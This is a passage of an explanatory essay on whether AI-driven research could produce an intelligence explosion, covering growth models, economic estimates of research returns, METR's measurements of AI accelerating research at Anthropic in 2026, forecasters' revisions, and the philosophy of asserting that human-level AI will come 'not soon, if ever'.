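- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

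Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable. But hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve, and data on past human research may be a poor guide, because there have rarely been more researchers than people could coordinate.

### The time round the loop

In dA/dt = kAʳ, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. The time A takes to become infinite is the sum of the times taken by each small gain, and each of those is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level. There is a singularity only if this total is finite. The total is finite if the speed is proportional to A², but it grows without limit if the speed is proportional to A × log A, even though A still grows faster than any exponential. In that second case the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A might go from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100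 million in equal periods and still be finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew.

There are few such cases while A improves continuously. But AI research proceeds in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and start using a new system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1, each generation adds A² to it, and a generation takes a year. Over five years, A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, with dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year.

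Ord's theorem states exactly when a process of this kind has a singularity. Both of these conditions must hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit.

If the generation times add up without limit, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, even over infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations happen before some date, and A passes every level by then.

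If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, although very slowly, so there is no singularity however large the gains. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and a gain of one unit per generation is enough to produce a singularity. A singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the generations than on making bigger improvements in each.

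Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, add up to four years.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more gradual. It assumed that a fixed amount would be spent each year on machines that would join the human computer scientists. The cost of computing halved every four years at first, and every two years once the machines matched the people. If each year's budget could buy the equivalent of all the human computer scientists at the starting price, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With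 a tenth of that budget they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff regarded the infinities as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

Real generation times probably cannot approach zero. AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software around a model, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model does not change. If generations have a minimum length and each one improves AI by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up until generations reach that length, then continues exponentially at the higher rate.

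Even when the return per round stays the same, the time each round takes can still greatly affect how fast a process grows. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium.

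Ord's theorem is a reason to think a singularity is less likely, but AI research could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers would make in ten.

### What to measure, and where growth ends

Researchers need a scale for A to measure r, but intelligence has no agreed scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each time. Ord observes that neither description is wrong.

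The choice of scale matters less for a singularity. If an AI's ability became infinite on one scale, the logarithm of that ability would become infinite on the same date. But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose A is the average time between a machine's mistakes on some kind of task. A becomes infinite when the machine becomes 100% reliable at that kind of task. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete is somewhat similar, since an AI might handle routine computer tasks of any length and still learn too slowly to do many human jobs.

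Even with a perfect scale, we could not be sure whether a singularity will happen, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has yet reached. Returns above the threshold for a year or two are evidence for a coming explosion, but they may fall later. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it does not lead to a singularity if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Fast growth can also have causes other than feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a delay and concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a loop that amplifies itself.

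Ord considers one course of events quite plausible:

1. People do nearly all the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its lower limit, and AI improves at a much faster but steady exponential rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling might come from the laws of physics, but it could be much lower. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits of their own, and the data may lack information that certain skills require. Ord also allows that the AI that starts the process might be unable to take it very far. If growth stopped below human level, a period of rapid self-improvement could end without producing human-level AI.

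### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on the returns

Yudkowsky thinks that the returns on reinvested intelligence are large, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection works without foresight, but it kept producing better brains, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If a roughly steady outside pressure produced steady gains, an AI that applied its own growing ability to increasing its intelligence should improve faster and faster.

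He adds that people have never been able to reinvest in this way. They developed farming, science and computers with brains they could not enlarge or speed up, whereas an AI could improve the system it thinks with. He also sees plenty of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

The evolutionary argument implies an explosion only if the returns are better than steady. If constant effort produces a constant gain each year, and effort becomes proportional to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A, so growth is only exponential. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution's returns were "linear or moderately superlinear", and that better thinking is worth far more than more thinking. Either could push r above 1, but we cannot measure r from fossils. He concedes that his summary of the evidence is greatly oversimplified and that the pressure on human ancestors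 to become cleverer was probably increasing. If it was, gains could have stayed steady even as further improvement became harder.

Thorstad argues that the returns will diminish. An intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating until machines were far beyond people, and he says that claiming this will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Research usually gets harder as it advances. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He adds that a single bottleneck would be enough to slow the process.

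Thorstad argues especially effectively against Chalmers's proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability. Chalmers supported it by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that the example compares people's ability to design machines, which differs from intelligence, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

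The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself determine whether the process runs away or slows, because Jones's model already includes it as β. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research effort needed to sustain it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the technology. That is far above the threshold of one, even though every step was harder than the last. Five is too high for AI research on a fixed number of chips, because the effort behind Moore's law included money and equipment, which do not double when AI becomes more efficient.

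Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess and Go. But he measures performance in those games by Elo rating, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. His other examples, which include weather prediction and protein folding, do not depend on Elo. Still, whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially depends partly on the units used to measure it.

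Thorstad's arguments are strong reasons to doubt that acceleration would continue through many orders of magnitude, but they bear much less on human-level AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His arguments would count against the early arrival of human-level AI only if reaching it required going much further than that.

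### How much sooner

Suppose human-level AI is ten years of research away at today's pace. If feedback raises the pace by 20% a year, after t years it is 1.2ᵗ times today's pace. The total research done in T years, measured in years of work at today's pace, is (1.2ᵀ − 1)/ln 1.2, which reaches ten after about 5.7 years.

Now suppose a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, caps the pace at 1.5 times today's. The pace reaches the cap after about 2.2 years, by which time researchers have done 2.7 years' work at today's pace. The remaining 7.3 years' worth takes another 4.8 years at the capped pace, so human-level AI arrives after about 7.1 years in all.

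The amount of remaining work changes how much the cap matters:

| Pace of research | Ten years of work left | A hundred years of work left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 10 years | 100 years |
| Rises 20% a year up to 1.5 times today's | 7.1 years | 67 years |
| Rises 20% a year without a cap | 5.7 years | 16 years |
| Starts rising at the same rate, then runs away | 4.6 years | 5.5 years |

In the last case, the growth rate of the pace is proportional to the pace itself. Nobody knows how much work remains before human-level AI. If little work remains, the estimates are only a few years apart, so even a loop that soon hits a bottleneck brings it noticeably sooner. If much work remains, reaching it takes a few years if the loop runs away and most of a lifetime if it doesn't.

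These calculations don't show that human-level AI is inevitable, because anyone who uses dA/dt = kAʳ with k above 0 has already assumed that progress never stops. Whatever r is, A eventually passes every finite level. Even with r at −1, it reaches 32 after 1,023 years. Ord notes that this unlimited growth comes from the simple form of the model and that other equations can easily give growth that levels off.

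The table also assumes that a known amount of ordinary work will be enough. If human-level AI also requires an undiscovered idea, researchers will probably find it sooner if research speeds up. But if they never find it, or no such idea exists, we can't work out a date for human-level AI from the pace of research, however fast it is.

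## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Economists have used past progress to estimate the returns to AI research, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway growth. Other researchers have measured how fast people work with AI. Their early results were discouraging, but by autumn 2026 AI was probably making research considerably faster at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

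### Returns in past research

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of a technology with the research effort behind it, and found that the same effort produced less and less growth in many fields, including crop yields, medicine and computer chips. Thorstad's figure for the effort behind Moore's law comes from their work. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

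As Moore's law shows, returns can stay far above the threshold of 1 even while every step gets harder. So economists have also estimated the returns for AI software itself, by comparing how fast programs become more efficient with how fast research effort grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

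| Software | Estimated by | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. All of these numbers are also difficult to apply to automated research. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress the researchers would have made without the extra chips.

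### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Automation would greatly increase the amount of thinking that goes into AI research, but it would not immediately provide more chips for experiments. The extra thinking might make up for the shortage, since researchers could design experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test each idea on a large model, which takes a lot of computing power.

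Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. It measures how much companies change their mix of the two inputs when the relative price changes. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and an intelligence explosion follows if the condition from the last section holds, that adding researchers speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. An explosion on a fixed number of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

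They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

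The two results differ because one measures computing power in calculations and the other in near-frontier experiments, which needed more calculations every year as models grew. A calculation became far cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, and companies bought many more calculations per researcher, as they would if computing power could replace labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so they probably cannot do without them.

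Calculations are the better unit if experiments of a fixed size remain informative however large the leading models become, while experiments are better if they have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu do not know which is right, and their data are too poor for them to find out. For example, their only figure for how computing power was split between research and training was OpenAI's 2024 ratio of 1 to 3, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

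### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects to the assumption in Jones's model that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

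AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. Improving only capability means the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and it gains no additional automated workers. With fixed numbers of chips and people, an explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1.

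Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, based mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are the ratio of these two growth rates, measured as continuous rates, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 times needed to sustain the process.

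The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete half the time:

1. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days.
2. About 46% of the growth came from better software. The rest came from additional computing power, which the model holds fixed.
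3. Judging by how long people took over 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
4. Research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the last few human tasks hold up everything else. Shrinking their share therefore raises the limit on research more than proportionately.

Together these give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, and multiplies by about 11 the most research that unlimited AI labour could achieve. The 3.45 is on the high side because it uses fairly favourable values for some inputs. When Tadepalli varied all inputs within plausible ranges, the median was 2.01.

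The lower of the two returns determines what happens, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Its returns were lower in 80% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A better measurement of how fast AI is becoming more efficient would resolve about 45% of the uncertainty, more than better measurements of all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of this rate differ by as much as a factor of ten.

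A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, research could stall even if both returns exceed 1. But the model also assumes that AI never automates the last of the research tasks, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely a more efficient one. Progress could be faster than the model predicts if either simplification is wrong.

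### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR directly measured how AI affects programming speed. Experienced programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is now mostly of historical interest because today's tools are far better.

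METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original programmers in the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers in the follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the benefit, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

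People's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them can be quite unreliable, as METR's first trial showed. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size. The amount of code produced is not a much better measure of research speed. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. When code takes less effort to write, researchers can test many ideas that they would once have rejected as not worth the trouble.

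### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

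They measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
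| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure was lower when all developers were included, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

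Like Elo ratings, the index has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean twice as much progress in any other sense.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made them because the information could accelerate its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned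 check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected a large acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

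Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August the company stated publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the same report. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. This agreement supports METR's later estimate only modestly, since all the figures come from one company's data.

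### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve because of better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
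2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of this amount, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the labour speed-up may need to be about ten times.

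Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The second step corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, which is a middle position in the dispute about computing power. A smaller speed-up would be enough if labour could easily replace experiments, but no amount of labour would double the pace if it could not replace them at all. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of about zero is probably too low, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more experiments to run. Even an estimate that is correct for today's level of automation might not hold if labour became a thousand times as plentiful.

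### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might reach the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

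The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement of a doubling. Cotra, however, took METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

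### Whether the gains compound

A doubled pace could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-time increase to a steady, higher rate. One year of data is too little to tell which. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with the same pace before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's estimate includes those models, but nobody outside can test them.

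Research on systems that improve themselves does not settle the matter either. One common method is to have a model attempt many problems, discard the attempts that reach wrong answers, and train the model on the rest. The model gets better at solving problems, but the method of improving it stays the same, so the second round may bring a smaller gain than the first. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of such systems, makes this distinction. It notes that a gain in one round does not guarantee a gain in the next, and that a series of better systems does not by itself show that the ability to make improvements has improved. A system can also get worse, because unreliable feedback may lead it to adopt harmful changes, and errors can accumulate from round to round.

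A year earlier, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) had counted "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He wrote that experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to about $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast AI is improving.

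El Louadi's claim that AI did not improve itself without people is still largely correct. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life". His broader conclusion, that progress depended entirely on resources under human control, has held up much less well because, if METR is right, AI now contributes a large part of Anthropic's progress while people remain in charge of the research.

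### What researchers and forecasters expect

In August and September 2025, before the acceleration was clear, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first help with programming, then take over parts of research projects and eventually run whole projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

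These numbers do not represent AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and looked for those who had worked on the subject, partly by asking participants to recommend others. Company researchers see unreleased models and know more about current progress, which could explain the split between companies and universities, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join those companies. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, which would make the speed-up even harder for outsiders to measure.

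The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts as new data arrived. Its coding forecasts use a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave only slightly earlier forecasts but used a different method. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so a threefold speed-up would become fivefold, then ninefold.

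METR's assessment caused a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than human-level AI, so the implied chance of human-level AI by then is at least as high.

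Their forecast depends on METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027, their 2025 scenario describing an intelligence explosion. If METR's guess about AI's share is much too high, they would lose their main reason for revising the forecast.

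Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) set out a different view on the same day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

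Slow organisations are a reason to expect a delay in AI's effects, but not necessarily in its arrival. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise around an AI that could already do most of its administrators' work. The gap between well-specified tasks and open-ended work matters more for human-level AI, which has to manage both. METR measured well-specified tasks, so its estimate is compatible with rapid progress on those and much slower progress on open-ended work.

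### Sooner, but not inevitable

The evidence that AI already brings further AI progress sooner is fairly good, at least at Anthropic and for well-specified tasks. How much sooner human-level AI will arrive is much less certain. Suppose it was ten years away at the earlier pace, and that AI's help raises the pace once and then never raises it again:

| Assumption | Years to human-level AI |
| --- | --- |
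| No help from AI | 10 |
| AI makes all progress 1.7 times as fast | 5.9 |
| AI makes all progress 1.3 times as fast | 7.7 |
| AI makes half the work 1.7 times as fast and does not help with the rest | 7.9 |

The third row uses METR's figure for models from all developers and assumes that AI again accounts for 80% of the increase. The last row assumes that AI speeds up checkable tasks but not open-ended ones. If the acceleration compounds, all the waits that include AI's help would be shorter.

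None of these measurements shows that human-level AI is inevitable. We would expect a speed-up in 2026 if human-level AI were certain to arrive, but also if governments were going to ban it in 2028 or if the last few abilities required an idea that nobody will ever have.

A precise measurement of the returns would not show whether human-level AI is inevitable either. Returns below 1 would rule out an explosion in Tadepalli's model, but progress would continue and could still reach human level. Returns above 1 would mean research could accelerate as long as people continued it and the returns stayed above 1. People can also change the pace. Less than four weeks after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model.

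The speed-up makes human-level AI more likely to arrive, because it leaves less time for something to stop the research. With the 2% yearly risk of a permanent stop from the railway example, a project that needs ten years has about an 82% chance of finishing. If AI's help shortens it to 5.9 years, the chance rises to about 89%. Both figures assume that there is a way to finish the project.

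## What a claim of "never" or "not soon, if ever" shows about the speaker's knowledge

Measurements of the pace of research can support or undermine a claim that human-level AI will not come soon, but they have little bearing on a claim that it will never come. To justify "never", a speaker has to know of a barrier to every method, or have grounds for being sure that people will never use one that works. To justify "not soon", the speaker needs to know roughly how much work is left and how quickly it is getting done, and can ignore any method that nobody will find until the next century. Adding "if ever" requires no knowledge of whether human-level AI will eventually arrive, because the phrase leaves that open.

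Two people can therefore agree about "soon" and disagree almost completely about "ever". Maya and Tom, two imaginary forecasters, both put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 5%:

| Forecaster | Within 20 years | Later | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Tom | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Maya and Tom can both honestly say "not soon, if ever", although Maya thinks human-level AI will probably arrive one day and Tom thinks it probably won't. Waiting 20 years without it would not show which of them was right, because both gave it only a 5% chance of arriving in that time. Maya's estimate that it will ever arrive should fall from 90% to about 89% (85/95), and Tom's from 10% to about 5% (5/95), so they would disagree at least as much as before. For the same reason, a sceptic's long record of correct "not soon" forecasts is little evidence that the sceptic is right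 about "never".

### The knowledge norm of assertion

Philosophers of language ask what a speaker has to know before stating something outright. The best-known answer is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". Williamson thinks this rule defines assertion, as the rules of chess define chess. Someone who breaks it still makes an assertion, but without the authority to make it, like a person who gives an order without being in charge.

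Much of the evidence comes from what sounds wrong in conversation. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" is absurd, even though both halves could be true. People often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and the speaker can't dismiss the question by replying that they never claimed to know. Many people also think it's wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, apparently because nobody knows this before the draw.

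"Human-level AI will never arrive, but I don't know that it won't" is absurd in the same way. So a person who says "never" presents themselves as knowing that it won't arrive. If Williamson is right, Tom shouldn't say "never" merely because he is 90% sure, just as he shouldn't tell someone that their ticket will lose.

A hedge changes what the speaker claims to know. Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* points out that words like "perhaps" and "I think" fit well with an admission of ignorance but badly with a claim to know. For example, "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" sounds strange. "If ever" is also a hedge, but it applies only to whether human-level AI will come at all, not to the claim that it won't come soon. A sceptic can naturally say "It won't come soon, if ever, and I don't know whether it will come at all." But "It won't come soon, if ever, though I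 don't know that it won't come soon" sounds wrong, because the speaker denies knowing what they have just asserted.

Someone who says human-level AI will come "not soon, if ever" is being modest about whether it will ever arrive, but is flatly asserting that it won't arrive soon. In December 2026, that assertion needs a lot of support. The speaker has to have an answer to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, such as a reason to think that the remaining work is very large or of a kind that AI does not speed up.

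Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, rejects the norm. He separates presenting oneself as knowing something from being required to know it, and argues that people don't even require assertions to be true. He disputes a well-known experiment by John Turri about Maria, a watch collector who keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she owns a certain Rolex. When the inventory wrongly listed the watch, over 80% of participants said Maria should not tell the guest she had it, compared with 3% when the inventory was right.

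Turri took this to show that people follow a rule against false assertions. But "should" can also refer to what would achieve a person's aims. When Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment, 180 of 202 participants said that Maria should not make the false statement. The researchers asked half of those 180 to choose between two explanations. About 64% said that Maria would fail to tell the truth as she intended but would not break a rule, and 35% said that she would also break a rule.

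For a listener, the outcome of this dispute matters less than the fact that people can break norms, just as some people drive without a licence although the law forbids it. Even if speakers ought to know what they assert, a flat "never" shows only that the speaker claims the authority of someone who knows.

### Are predictions an exception?

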